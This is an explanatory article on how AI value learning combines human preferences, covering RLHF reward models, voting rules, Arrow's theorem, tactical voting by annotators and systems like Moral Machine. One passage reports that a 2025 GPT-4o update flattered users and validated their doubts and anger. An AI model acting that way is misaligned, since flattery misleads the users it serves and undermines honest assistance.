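# Combining human preferences for AI value learning: voting rules, comparisons of welfare between people, and preference elicitation

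## The problem of learning values from people who disagree

Value learning is the part of AI research in which a system infers its objective from what people choose, rank or say. Programmers can write down the objective themselves for a thermostat, where one number measures success, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a considerate style of driving. Developers therefore collect human judgements and fit an objective to them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method of this kind, emerged as a way to handle problems that are hard to specify (Lambert, 2025).

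Learning values from one person is mostly a statistical problem, because people choose inconsistently and a finite number of choices doesn't reveal all their preferences. Having many people adds another problem, since they disagree about what counts as a good outcome while the system acts on one objective. An aggregation rule is any procedure that takes each person's preferences and returns one choice or ranking for the group. Economists, philosophers and political scientists study such rules in social choice theory, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's work in 1785 and took its modern form with Kenneth Arrow's in 1951.

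### Standing, measurement and aggregation

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) divides the design of a system that learns society's values into three decisions: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what each of those people thinks), and aggregation (how to combine their views into a single view that guides the system).

A self-driving car involves all three. If the car learns its driving style from its occupants, only they have standing, even though the pollution from the speed they enjoy affects everyone else. Baum cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 percent depending on how the car's software drove. The manufacturer must also decide whether to learn from how the occupants drive or from their questionnaire answers, since the two may not agree. If occupants differ, the car still needs one default setting.

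Baum argues that designers cannot hand these decisions to the system. A system could poll people about whom to poll, but somebody has to choose whom it asks first. He compares this to women's suffrage, where women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. He concludes that society has many possible aggregate views, depending on how the designer sets up the process, so a designer who defers to "society" has already made ethical choices. Baum thinks this weakens the case for basing an AI's ethics on social choice at all.

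Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from a similar observation but reach a different recommendation. They argue that because developers already pool judgements from people who disagree, they should choose the rule for doing so deliberately, using what is known about each rule from social choice theory. The choice can change the outcome, as in the paper's example with 23 voters and three options, where three well-known voting rules produce three different winners. Baum's objection is a reason not to treat any such rule as neutral, but it does not let developers avoid the problem, since on his own account a designer who builds in a fixed ethical view gives standing to whoever picked that view.

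The focus here is measurement and aggregation, since voting rules and utility scales apply to a group of people that has already been chosen. Standing, the question of whose values count, may matter more in practice. Baum points out that about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and that future generations could vastly outnumber the living.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the value-learning method that made chatbots usable. It begins with a language model that developers have already trained to predict text and then to answer questions. In its basic form it has four steps:

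1. The language model produces two different answers to the same request.
2. An annotator, a person whose judgements become training data, reads both and picks the better one, usually by a stated criterion such as helpfulness.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. This is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for the whole answer.
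4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the fourth step, the reward model replaces the annotators. Anything it did not learn from their choices has no influence on the language model unless the developers collect more choices.

Getting from choices to scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a paper of 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of answers A and B. The probability that an annotator prefers A is then

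P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The two forms are equivalent, and both appear in *RENEW* (2026), which applies the same method to learned simulations of an environment. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, so the probability that an annotator chooses A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A gap of 2 raises the probability to about 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5.

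Training runs this calculation backwards, starting from the known choices and looking for the scores that make them most probable. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the annotator's actual choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B, so an unexpected choice narrows the gap more than an expected one widens it. If annotators chose A in 73 cases out of 100, the best-fitting gap is again about 1.

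But 73 choices out of 100 for A produce the same scores whether a hundred people each have a 73 percent chance of picking A, or 73 people firmly want A and 27 firmly want B. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, RLHF assumes that one true reward function lies behind all the choices and that departures from it are noise. When the annotators in fact hold different values, fitting a single reward model combines their preferences by a rule nobody chose, and the paper calls the result "rather intransparent or flawed". Under certain conditions that rule is the Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank.

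### What one person's choices reveal

Ordinal information is a person's ranking of the options, while cardinal information also includes how much they prefer one option to another. A utility function assigns higher numbers to options the person prefers. For someone who prefers A to B and B to C, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 form a valid utility function, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Consistent choices between guaranteed outcomes fit both sets of numbers, so they provide only ordinal information.

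Choices that involve chance give more information. Suppose the same person is indifferent between getting B for certain and taking a gamble with a 70 percent chance of A and a 30 percent chance of C. The standard assumption is that people value a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. B's utility must then be 70 percent of the way from C's to A's. If C has utility 0 and A has utility 1, then B has 0.7. If C has 20 and A has 100, then B has 76. In both cases, the difference in utility between B and C is seven-thirds of the difference between A and B.

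These two sets of numbers also predict the same choice in every other gamble over A, B and C. In general, multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive number and adding any constant doesn't change the predicted choices. So the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, which can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Asking the same person about more gambles would not help, because every possible answer fits all the rescaled versions equally well.

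The zero point of reward scores is similarly arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device". The formula above does fix a unit, but that unit measures how consistently an annotator chooses. A one-point gap means the annotator picks the higher-scored option 73 percent of the time, and doubling all the scores would raise that to 88 percent. A careful reader and a hurried one might care equally about getting A, yet the careful reader's choices would be more consistent and would yield larger gaps. A developer who reads the gaps as strength of preference must therefore also assume that people choose more consistently the more they care.

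The choice of scale doesn't change which option is best for a single person, but it does matter when a developer adds one person's utilities to another's. The total depends on how one person's units convert into the other's, and economists and philosophers dispute whether any fact determines the conversion rate.

Some annotation schemes ask how much better the preferred answer is, but Lambert reports that the most common practice is to discard that detail and keep only which answer won. Meta used the size of the difference to train Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. This result is about training performance and doesn't show whether the ratings accurately reflected how much people cared.

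Even the order may be unreliable. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, calls the difficulty of inferring what a person wants from their behaviour the "inversion problem". In its example, a smart pantry records its owner taking crisps whenever they are available and infers a preference for crisps, though the owner would rather eat better and is giving in to habit. Annotators may also get tired over a long session, or answer differently depending on which examples they have just read. Any rule for combining preferences inherits these errors.

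### Human comparisons in current training

RLHF received the most attention when ChatGPT appeared, and developers have since added other methods alongside it. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert treats it as one part of post-training, the work that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The other parts are imitation of good example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether, say, the solution to a mathematics problem is correct, so nobody needs to ask people which answer they prefer. Developers still use preference methods for what a program cannot check, and Lambert sees their main effect there, in style and in subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. He still regards them as a core stage that developers cannot easily do without.

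A language model can also replace the human judge in a comparison. In constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a language model applies them. According to Conitzer and colleagues, a feedback model receives a request, two candidate answers and some of the principles, and assigns a probability to each answer. These probabilities become training data for a reward model.

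Anthropic has since given written principles a larger role. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the current version of the document, describes its role in training as "crucial". When Anthropic published it in January 2026, the company said that it uses the text at various stages of training and that its model Claude ranks possible responses to produce data for later models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), post-training aims at the values in the constitution, but the company still engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic does not quantify how much these selections count relative to the rest of the training.

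OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the weighing itself more directly. It explains that OpenAI scores answers on several reward signals at once: whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. The company attributed this behaviour to the new signal and other changes, which it said had together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding such behaviour in check. OpenAI may train its later models differently, but the episode shows that changing how a company combines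 judgements can change how its model behaves.

Human comparisons are therefore one of several inputs, and their weight has not been published. The aggregation problem extends beyond these comparisons because people disagree about principles as well as answers. Conitzer and colleagues ask how a developer should turn diverse preferences into a representative constitution. Anthropic sought comments on its 2026 constitution from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. Choosing whom to consult is a decision about standing, or whose views count, while deciding how to reconcile conflicting comments is a matter of aggregation.

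### A group of five

An aggregation rule takes as input a preference profile, which lists everyone's preferences over the same options. *Aggregation* calls a rule that picks a single winner a social choice function, and a rule that ranks all the options for the group a social welfare function.

A small profile is enough to set such rules against each other. Suppose five annotators consider three possible answers to the same request, labelled blue, red and green:

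- Three people rank blue over red over green.
- Two people rank red over green over blue.

Three people rank blue first, red second and green last. The other two rank red first, green second and blue last. Nobody ranks red last, and all five prefer red to green. The profile is ordinal, so it would be the same whether the two people who put blue last found it slightly worse than green or could not accept it at all.

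## Counting first choices, ranks and pairwise majorities

The five annotators' rankings do not settle which answer should represent the group, because voting rules use different parts of a ranking. Five rules cover most of the possibilities:

- Plurality rule counts first choices. The option with the most wins, whether or not it has more than half of them.
- Instant runoff, also known as ranked-choice voting, begins with first choices too. If no option has more than half, the one with the fewest drops out and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice among those left. This repeats until one option has a majority.
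- The Borda count gives an option one point for every option placed below it in each person's ranking. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. The highest total wins.
- Copeland's rule compares the options two at a time. An option's score is the number of rivals it beats by a majority, and the highest score wins.
- Kemeny's rule selects a complete ranking. Each possible ranking scores one point whenever a person puts a pair of options in the same order as that ranking does. The ranking with the most points wins, and its top option is the group's choice.

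Plurality counts only first choices. Instant runoff uses someone's lower choices only after the higher ones have been eliminated, so their second choice never counts if their favourite stays in. The other three rules use the whole ranking. Young (1994) points out in *Optimal Group Decisions* that an option's Borda total equals the number of votes it would receive across all its head-to-head contests, so a developer could calculate all three results from one table of pairwise votes.

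These rules keep different information from that table. Copeland's rule keeps only the winner of each contest, so a majority of one counts as much as unanimity. The Borda count adds up an option's votes but loses track of which rival they were against. Kemeny's rule keeps both the size of each majority and the pair it concerns, but it is harder to compute. Ten options have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, and *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that finding the Kemeny winner is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as options are added.

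### Nine people and three winners

Suppose nine people rank three options:

- Four people rank A over B over C.
- Three people rank C over B over A.
- Two people rank B over C over A.

A has four first choices, C has three and B has two, so A wins under plurality. But the other five people all put A last, so A would lose a head-to-head vote against either B or C by 5 to 4. An option that loses head-to-head to every rival is called a Condorcet loser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes plurality's ability to elect a Condorcet loser as the method's most pervasive problem, which Borda noticed in the eighteenth century.

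A wins because the five people who oppose it split their first choices between B and C. Instant runoff fixes that split. No option has five first choices, so B drops out, its two supporters move to C, and C beats A by 5 to 4. But six of the nine people prefer B to C, and five prefer B to A. B is therefore the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each of the others, yet instant runoff eliminates it in the first round because it has the fewest first choices.

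The remaining rules all choose B. In the Borda count, A gets 2 points from each of four people, for a total of 8. C also gets 8, with 2 points from each of three people and 1 from each of two. B gets 2 points from each of two people and 1 from each of the other seven, for a total of 11. Under Copeland's rule, B has two pairwise wins, C has one and A has none. Kemeny's rule selects the ranking B, C, A, which agrees with 16 of the 27 pairwise judgements (nine people each judging three pairs). The next best ranking, B, A, C, agrees with 15.

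The rules split differently for the group of five annotators. Blue has three of the five first choices, a majority, so it wins under plurality and instant runoff. It also beats red and green by 3 to 2 each, so it is the Condorcet winner and wins under Copeland's rule. Kemeny's rule selects the ranking blue, red, green, which agrees with 11 of the annotators' 15 pairwise preferences. Only the Borda count picks red, with 7 points against 6 for blue and 2 for green.

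Green's position explains this result. The three people who prefer blue to red each rank blue one place above red, which gives blue a lead of three points. The two who prefer red each rank green between red and blue, which gives red four points over blue. Without green, blue would win the Borda count by 3 to 2.

| Rule | What it uses | Nine people | Five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First choices | A | Blue |
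| Instant runoff | First choices among the options still in | C | Blue |
| Borda count | Number of options below each option | B | Red |
| Copeland | Winner of each pairwise contest | B | Blue |
| Kemeny | Votes in each pairwise contest | B | Blue |

### The case for majorities

In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for choices between two options, majority rule is the only method that meets four conditions: it treats all people alike, it treats both options alike, it never rejects an option that everyone prefers, and it makes an option that is tied or ahead win outright if it gains any more support. Annotators in basic RLHF compare two answers at a time. May's theorem makes a strong case for going with the majority on a single pair, but problems arise when a developer must combine many pairs.

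Condorcet proposed that, with three or more options, the winner should be the one that beats each of the others by a majority, whenever such an option exists. He was arguing against Borda, who had presented his points method to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770. Young recounts that Condorcet, in his treatise of 1785, sarcastically called it the method of a famous mathematician and gave a counterexample with 81 voters and three candidates. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and beats Jack easily, yet Paul wins the Borda count by 109 points to 101.

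Changing the number of points for each place would not help. Peter has 31 first places and 39 second places, while Paul has 39 first places and 31 second places, so Peter can win only if a second place earns more than a first. Condorcet blamed this on the points method mixing up votes comparing Peter with Paul and votes comparing either of them with Jack. Among the five annotators, green affects the result between blue and red in the same way that Jack affects the result between Peter and Paul.

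In value learning, this dependence on a third option gives power to whoever chooses the options. Developers decide which answers the annotators see. In the group of five, they could switch the Borda winner from blue to red by adding green, which nobody ranks first. One of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem, which limits every rule that turns rankings into a group ranking, forbids this kind of dependence.

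Pairwise majorities can form a cycle, a weakness that Condorcet discovered. If one person ranks A over B over C, a second ranks B over C over A and a third ranks C over A over B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. No Condorcet winner exists, and Copeland's rule returns a three-way tie. When the majorities differ in size, Kemeny's rule can still produce a ranking. In Young's example, 60 voters compare three policies for reducing crime. Hiring more police beats longer sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences beat training for ex-convicts by 42 to 18, and training beats more police by 35 to 25. With three options in a cycle, Kemeny's rule drops the narrowest majority, here the one for police over sentences, and keeps the other two, which puts sentences first, training second and police third.

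If every possible ranking is equally likely, seven voters choosing among five options produce such a cycle 21.5 percent of the time, and the probability approaches certainty as the number of options grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that real electorates are not like this. The most comprehensive survey of actual elections, it reports, found few cycles, though researchers still disagree about how common they are because ballots rarely record every pairwise comparison. Michael Regenwetter and his colleagues found that plurality, the Borda count and Condorcet's methods agreed perfectly on data from a variety of elections. But those elections had a fixed, fairly short list of candidates, while a language model can produce any number of answers to the same request, so rules that agree in elections may still rank AI outputs differently.

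Instant runoff avoids cycles, but extra support can make an option lose. Suppose 17 people vote: six rank A over B over C, five rank C over A over B, four rank B over C over A, and two rank B over A over C. C has the fewest first choices and is eliminated, its five votes go to A, and A wins by 11 to 6. Now suppose the last two people move A up to first place and change nothing else. B then has the fewest first choices, its four remaining votes go to C, and C wins by 9 to 8. Under plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule, moving an option up in someone's ranking never hurts it. This is a serious drawback of instant runoff for a training process that is supposed to make a model produce more of what people like.

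### Compromise and merging groups

The Borda count favours options that few people rank low. It picks B in the group of nine and red in the group of five, and nobody ranks either winner last. A developer might want this property in an assistant that gives the same kind of answer to millions of people. But in the group of five, three annotators lose their first choice to please the other two. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad blue is for the two who rank it last, which can't be learned from a ranking.

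Another argument for the Borda count concerns a developer merging groups of annotators. Suppose six more annotators join the original five. Two rank blue over green over red, two rank green over red over blue, and two rank red over blue over green. Each option has two first places, two second places and two last places, and each beats one rival by 4 to 2 and loses to the other by the same margin. Any rule that treats all people equally and all options equally must produce a three-way tie among these six, so one might expect adding them not to change the original result.

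Under the Borda count they do, because each option gains six points. The totals become 13 for red, 12 for blue and 8 for green, so red still wins. Under pairwise majority, the winner changes from blue to red, which now beats blue by 6 to 5 and green by 7 to 4. Blue won among the five and tied for first among the six, but it loses among all eleven.

The condition that fails here is called reinforcement. It requires that when two separate groups face the same options and share at least one winner, the winners in the combined group are exactly the options that won in both. The example shows that any rule that treats all people equally and all options equally, and always elects the Condorcet winner, must violate reinforcement. Instant runoff also violates it. In the combined group, green is eliminated with two first choices, both of its supporters move to red, and red beats blue by 6 to 5.

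Young proved in 1975 that a rule that takes rankings as input awards points by rank if and only if it treats people alike, treats options alike, satisfies reinforcement and is continuous. Continuity means that enough copies of one group will outweigh any other group. Plurality awards one point for first place and none for the rest, so it also meets these conditions, and the theorem doesn't favour the Borda count over it. Young had shown a year earlier that additional conditions single out the Borda count.

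Reinforcement matters in annotation when a company collects judgements in batches, from several contractors, in several countries and over many months. An answer that wins in every batch also wins in the pooled data under a points rule, but it might not under a majority-based rule. The result could then depend on whether the company pools the judgements before or after applying the rule.

The mathematician Donald Saari uses balanced groups to defend Borda's verdict in Condorcet's own example. He observes that 33 of the 81 voters form two such groups and argues that their opinions cancel out. The remaining 48 all put Jack last and prefer Paul to Peter by 28 to 20, which makes Paul the natural choice.

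Supporters of majority rule can reject the premise. Four of the six annotators in the balanced group prefer red to blue, and treating the group as neutral discards that preference because of what the same people think about green. The two sides disagree about whether a person's view of a third option is relevant evidence when the group chooses between two others. Theorems cannot resolve this disagreement, and the encyclopedia describes the debate between Condorcet's winner and Borda's as unsettled.

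### Right answers and competing claims

The arguments so far are about treating people's rankings fairly. Condorcet also wanted to find the best option for society. He thought that one really existed and that voters were trying to identify it but sometimes made mistakes. Young calls this approach "rationalist". The "relativist" view, which dominates modern social choice theory, is that people disagree mainly because their values differ and that a voting rule should find a fair compromise.

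If a question has a right answer, voting can be analysed as a way of estimating it. Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If people judge independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. For example, if each person is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 73 percent of the time in a group of nine and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101.

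The vote counts also determine how strong the evidence is. In Young's example, 100 such people vote 55 to 45 for option a over option b. This split is about 58 times as probable if a is better as it is if b is better, since (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58. If each option was equally likely to be the better one before the vote, the probability that a is better is now about 98 percent.

Annotators may not satisfy either assumption. Those who follow the same instructions, or are swayed by the same confident tone, make the same mistakes, and hiring more of them does not correct a shared error. On questions that most people get wrong, individual accuracy is below one half, and the theorem then implies that a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer.

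The same reasoning extends to three or more options. Write p for the probability that a person orders any given pair correctly, M for the total number of pairwise judgements, and s for the number that agree with a particular ranking. If that ranking is the true one, the probability of the votes is proportional to

pˢ × (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ˢ

Since p is above one half, the ranking with the highest s makes the votes most probable, and Kemeny's rule selects that ranking. Condorcet also concluded that an option that beats every other is most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that this is not strictly true and that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option.

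The five annotators illustrate his point. The two possible rankings that put blue first agree with 11 and 6 of the 15 pairwise judgements, and the two that put red first agree with 10 and 9. Let p be the probability that a single judgement is right, and let x = p/(1 − p). If all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, the ratio of blue's probability of being best to red's is (x¹¹ + x⁶)/(x¹⁰ + x⁹). If judgements are right 70 percent of the time, blue has a 62 percent chance of being best and red 37 percent. At 55 percent accuracy, red leads with 44 percent against 40. The lead switches from red to blue as accuracy rises past about 59 percent. Below that level, blue's narrow wins could easily be due to chance, while red's unanimous win over green is still fairly good evidence that red is not the worst.

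Some of the questions annotators judge have a right answer, such as whether a summary matches its source or a program does what the user asked for. Conitzer and colleagues cite this as a reason to consult many people, since research on voting about facts suggests that doing so makes feedback more accurate. But annotators also judge how blunt an assistant should be, or how it should discuss abortion. If two of the five prefer red because they hold different values, there is no true ranking to estimate, and the calculation above would treat their values as mistakes. RLHF's standard assumption of one true reward plus noise applies the estimation view to every judgement.

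The distinction also affects whether everyone's vote should count equally. If three members of a committee are right 60 percent of the time and two are right 90 percent of the time, the most accurate rule gives each of the two better judges about 5.4 times the weight of each of the other three. A developer could reasonably weight annotators this way when they check facts. If the developer did the same when annotators disagree about values, people would lose influence merely because they differ from whatever standard the developer uses to measure accuracy.

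Different kinds of decision therefore suit different rules. For a choice between two options, majority rule is the best-supported rule on either view. For a factual question with several possible answers, Kemeny's rule gives the most likely ranking, but the Borda count may be better at identifying the single best answer when judgements are poor. When people make competing claims, choosing between a majority winner and a compromise is a value judgement that the developer has to make and defend. One batch of annotations may contain all three kinds of decision, so a single rule for the whole dataset is hard to justify.

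### Two systems that aggregated moral judgements

Researchers were using computers to combine people's moral judgements before RLHF became common. The Moral Machine website showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups the car should sacrifice. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used more than 18 million of these choices, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that chooses between such outcomes.

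The method has four steps. The first collects people's comparisons. The second fits a separate model to each person, with a weight for each of 23 features, such as the number of victims, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. A person's utility for an outcome is the weighted sum of its features plus random noise, much like the Bradley–Terry model except that the noise follows a bell curve. The third step averages everyone's weights into one summary model, because a car in an emergency has no time to evaluate a million models. The fourth scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score.

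This last step uses no voting rule. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if a population's rankings all come from one model of this kind, then plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule all accept the highest-scoring option as a winner. The same is true of any other rule that treats all people equally and all options equally, and under which gaining support never hurts an option. They therefore call the choice of rule "moot".

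The proof relies on a condition called swap dominance. One option swap-dominates another if every ranking that places it higher is at least as common as the same ranking with the two exchanged. In the group of five, neither blue nor red swap-dominates the other. Three people rank blue, red, green and nobody ranks red, blue, green, which favours blue. But two people rank red, green, blue and nobody ranks blue, green, red, which favours red. Voting rules can disagree about this group because its members have conflicting preferences, whereas the summary model treats all disagreement as noise around one set of weights. The theorem makes the choice of voting rule unimportant only after averaging has combined people's conflicting preferences. Averaging is also an aggregation rule, and because it adds up different people's utilities, it assumes that their units are comparable.

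To test how much the averaging changed the result, the researchers compared the summary model's choice with a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models in 3,000 simulated dilemmas. The two matched in 98.2 percent of cases with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. This agreement doesn't show that the individual models were accurate, and each was fitted to only about 14 comparisons. In a separate simulation with artificial voters, the group choice was correct 84.3 percent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 percent with 100. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and cite later work that predicted people's choices better by assuming that individuals' weights come from a common distribution. They also concede that gender and profession are contentious grounds for deciding who lives.

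The later paper *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using such data as a benchmark for ethical decisions. That benchmark would score an algorithm by how closely it matched the aggregated survey, and so would use opinions as a proxy for moral facts. The objection is sound if the votes are meant to estimate a moral truth, since nothing shows that the website's visitors are right more often than not. It is weaker against the original proposal, which recommended voting because there are no agreed principles to check against. But that proposal still needs a justification for letting those visitors decide for everyone else on the road.

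WeBuildAI (2019) applied the approach to a smaller and better-defined group. It helped 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh, decide which of several hundred organisations should receive each food donation. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy. For each donation, each voter's model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count then combined the rankings. Disagreements between donors and volunteers could therefore affect each decision, whereas averaging the voters' preferences would have hidden them.

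Later writers treat WeBuildAI mainly as a model of participation. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites it as evidence that involving a community can bring an algorithm's outputs closer to local values, and warns that people tire of repeated consultations that lead to nothing tangible. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes a similar use of the Borda count for AI systems assembled from models contributed by different people, with each model ranking the options in place of a person. The paper presents this as one possible form of governance but does not implement it, and the researchers assembled and ran the experimental systems themselves.

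## Limits on every rule that uses only rankings

Pairwise majorities can form a cycle, and under the Borda count, how voters rank a third option can affect which of two others ranks higher. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based on rankings can avoid both problems for every possible profile, unless it overrides unanimous preferences or gives one person all the power.

### Arrow's theorem

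Arrow studied rules that turn a preference profile into a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for such a rule:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result always runs from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never forms a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
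- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences the group ranking follows whatever everyone else thinks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.

With two options, majority rule meets all five conditions. With three or more options and at least two people, no rule does.

The Borda count fails independence, since removing green from the group of five changes the winner from red to blue. Strictly, though, Arrow's condition compares two profiles over the same options, while this example compares a longer list of options with a shorter one. According to the encyclopedia, Arrow caused confusion here by using the example of a candidate who dies after the vote.

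The Borda count fails the strict version too. Suppose green stays on the list, but the two people who rank red first move green from second place to last. Blue now gets 8 points, red 7 and green 0. All five people still order blue and red as they did before, yet the group's order has reversed.

Pairwise majority voting passes independence because it never looks at a third option. It fails social ordering whenever the majorities form a cycle.

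### Why the conditions conflict

One standard proof takes a rule that meets the other four conditions and shows that it must have a dictator. A set of people is decisive if, for any two options, the group ranking puts one above the other whenever everyone in the set does, no matter how everyone else ranks them. Weak Pareto makes the whole population decisive, and a dictator is a decisive set with only one member.

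1. A set that wins once against everyone else is decisive. Suppose everyone in the set prefers A to B, everyone else prefers B to A, and the group ranks A above B. Now let the set rank A over B over C, while everyone else puts B above both A and C. The group still ranks A above B, by independence, and it ranks B above C because everyone does. It must therefore rank A above C. But the people outside the set could have ordered A and C either way, so the set gets its way on that pair whatever they think. Similar steps cover every other pair.
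2. A decisive set of two or more people contains a smaller decisive set. Split it into two parts. Let the first part rank A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and everyone else C over A over B. Both parts prefer B to C, so the group ranks B above C. If the group also ranks A above C, the first part has won against everyone else and is decisive by step 1. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A, which puts B above A. Only the second part prefers B to A, so the second part is decisive.
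3. Start with the whole population and keep applying step 2. Since the number of people is finite, the process ends with a single person, who is a dictator.

The rankings in step 2 are the ones that produce a cycle under pairwise majority. Step 1 of the proof doesn't hold for the Borda count, because a group that gets its way on two options under one set of rankings may not under another. Suppose three people prefer blue to red and two prefer red to blue. Blue beats red when everyone ranks green last, but red beats blue when the two put green second.

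### Ranking tactically

Arrow's theorem takes the rankings as given, but people can lie about them. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that when at least three options can win, any strategyproof rule that picks a single winner without using chance is a dictatorship.

In the group of five, red wins the Borda count with 7 points to blue's 6. Suppose two of the three blue supporters falsely report that they prefer blue to green and green to red. Blue keeps its 6 points, red falls to 5 and green rises to 4, so blue wins. One of them acting alone could only produce a tie.

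Tactical voting can also leave everyone worse off. If the three blue supporters rank red last, and the two red supporters respond by putting green first to stop blue, green wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and red's 2, even though all five people prefer red to green.

Other rules have the same weakness. In the group of nine, A wins under plurality with four first choices. The three people who rank C first prefer B to A. If they voted for B instead, B would win by 5 to 4.

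An annotator using the Borda tactic would need to know how the developer combines judgements, that blue and red are the close contenders, and that a second annotator will use it too. A worker on a data platform would struggle to find all this out. Annotators in basic RLHF also see only two answers at a time, so they would have to be shown red and green together and claim to prefer green. Users who press feedback buttons in a public chatbot could organise more easily, and some may care a great deal about how it answers political questions.

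Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show how one annotator, acting alone, can gain by misreporting their preferences. In their example, the first annotator cares only about one feature of an answer and the second only about another. Answer *a* has half a unit of each feature, while answer *b* has three quarters of a unit of the first feature and none of the second. If both annotators are honest, total utility is 1 for *a* and 0.75 for *b*, so the system picks *a*. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as the other annotator likes it, their weights on that feature cancel out. The totals become 0.5 for *a* and 0.75 for *b*, so the system picks *b*, and the first annotator's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

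The researchers prove that two existing methods for learning from diverse annotators are open to such lies, and that in the worst case a single liar can ruin the result for one of them. They then use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that ruling out lies completely has a high price. With k annotators, a strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility. For instance, suppose each of five annotators has a favourite answer worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all five value a sixth answer at 0.99. A dictator's favourite gives an average utility of 0.2, against 0.99 for the compromise. (This assumes that the annotators' utilities share a unit.)

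Their remedy is to estimate each annotator's weight on every feature separately and take the median for each feature. Someone whose weight is above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. The system then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimate consistent with the data. The gain from lying shrinks towards zero as each annotator provides more data.

This guarantee requires that utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the system can adjust each feature independently. The guarantee of good average utility also requires the median weight to be close to the mean, which would not hold if a large minority cared intensely about something the rest ignored. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often annotators lie.

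*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists strategic manipulation as an unsolved problem. One technique it reviews, developed for auctions, trains the rule with a penalty for the most that any participant could gain by lying. Training has to search for the lie that gains the most, and if the search is poor, the rule seems harder to manipulate than it is.

### Near-duplicate answers

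A language model can write the same answer in many slightly different ways. Suppose someone adds a slightly worse copy of blue to the group of five, and everyone ranks the copy directly below the original. Blue gains a point from each of the five people, while red gains one only from the two who prefer it to blue. Blue now wins the Borda count by 11 points to 9. Under plurality, a copy hurts the original by splitting its first-choice votes. Instant runoff resists copies, because when one is eliminated, its votes pass to the other.

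In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed that adding copies of an option should not change which option wins, a condition known as independence of clones. This matters for AI because annotators usually compare answers written by a model, and the kinds of answer the model writes most often have the most copies in the data. Under a rule that violates the condition, an answer could gain or lose reward because of what the model tends to write, even if nobody's preferences change.

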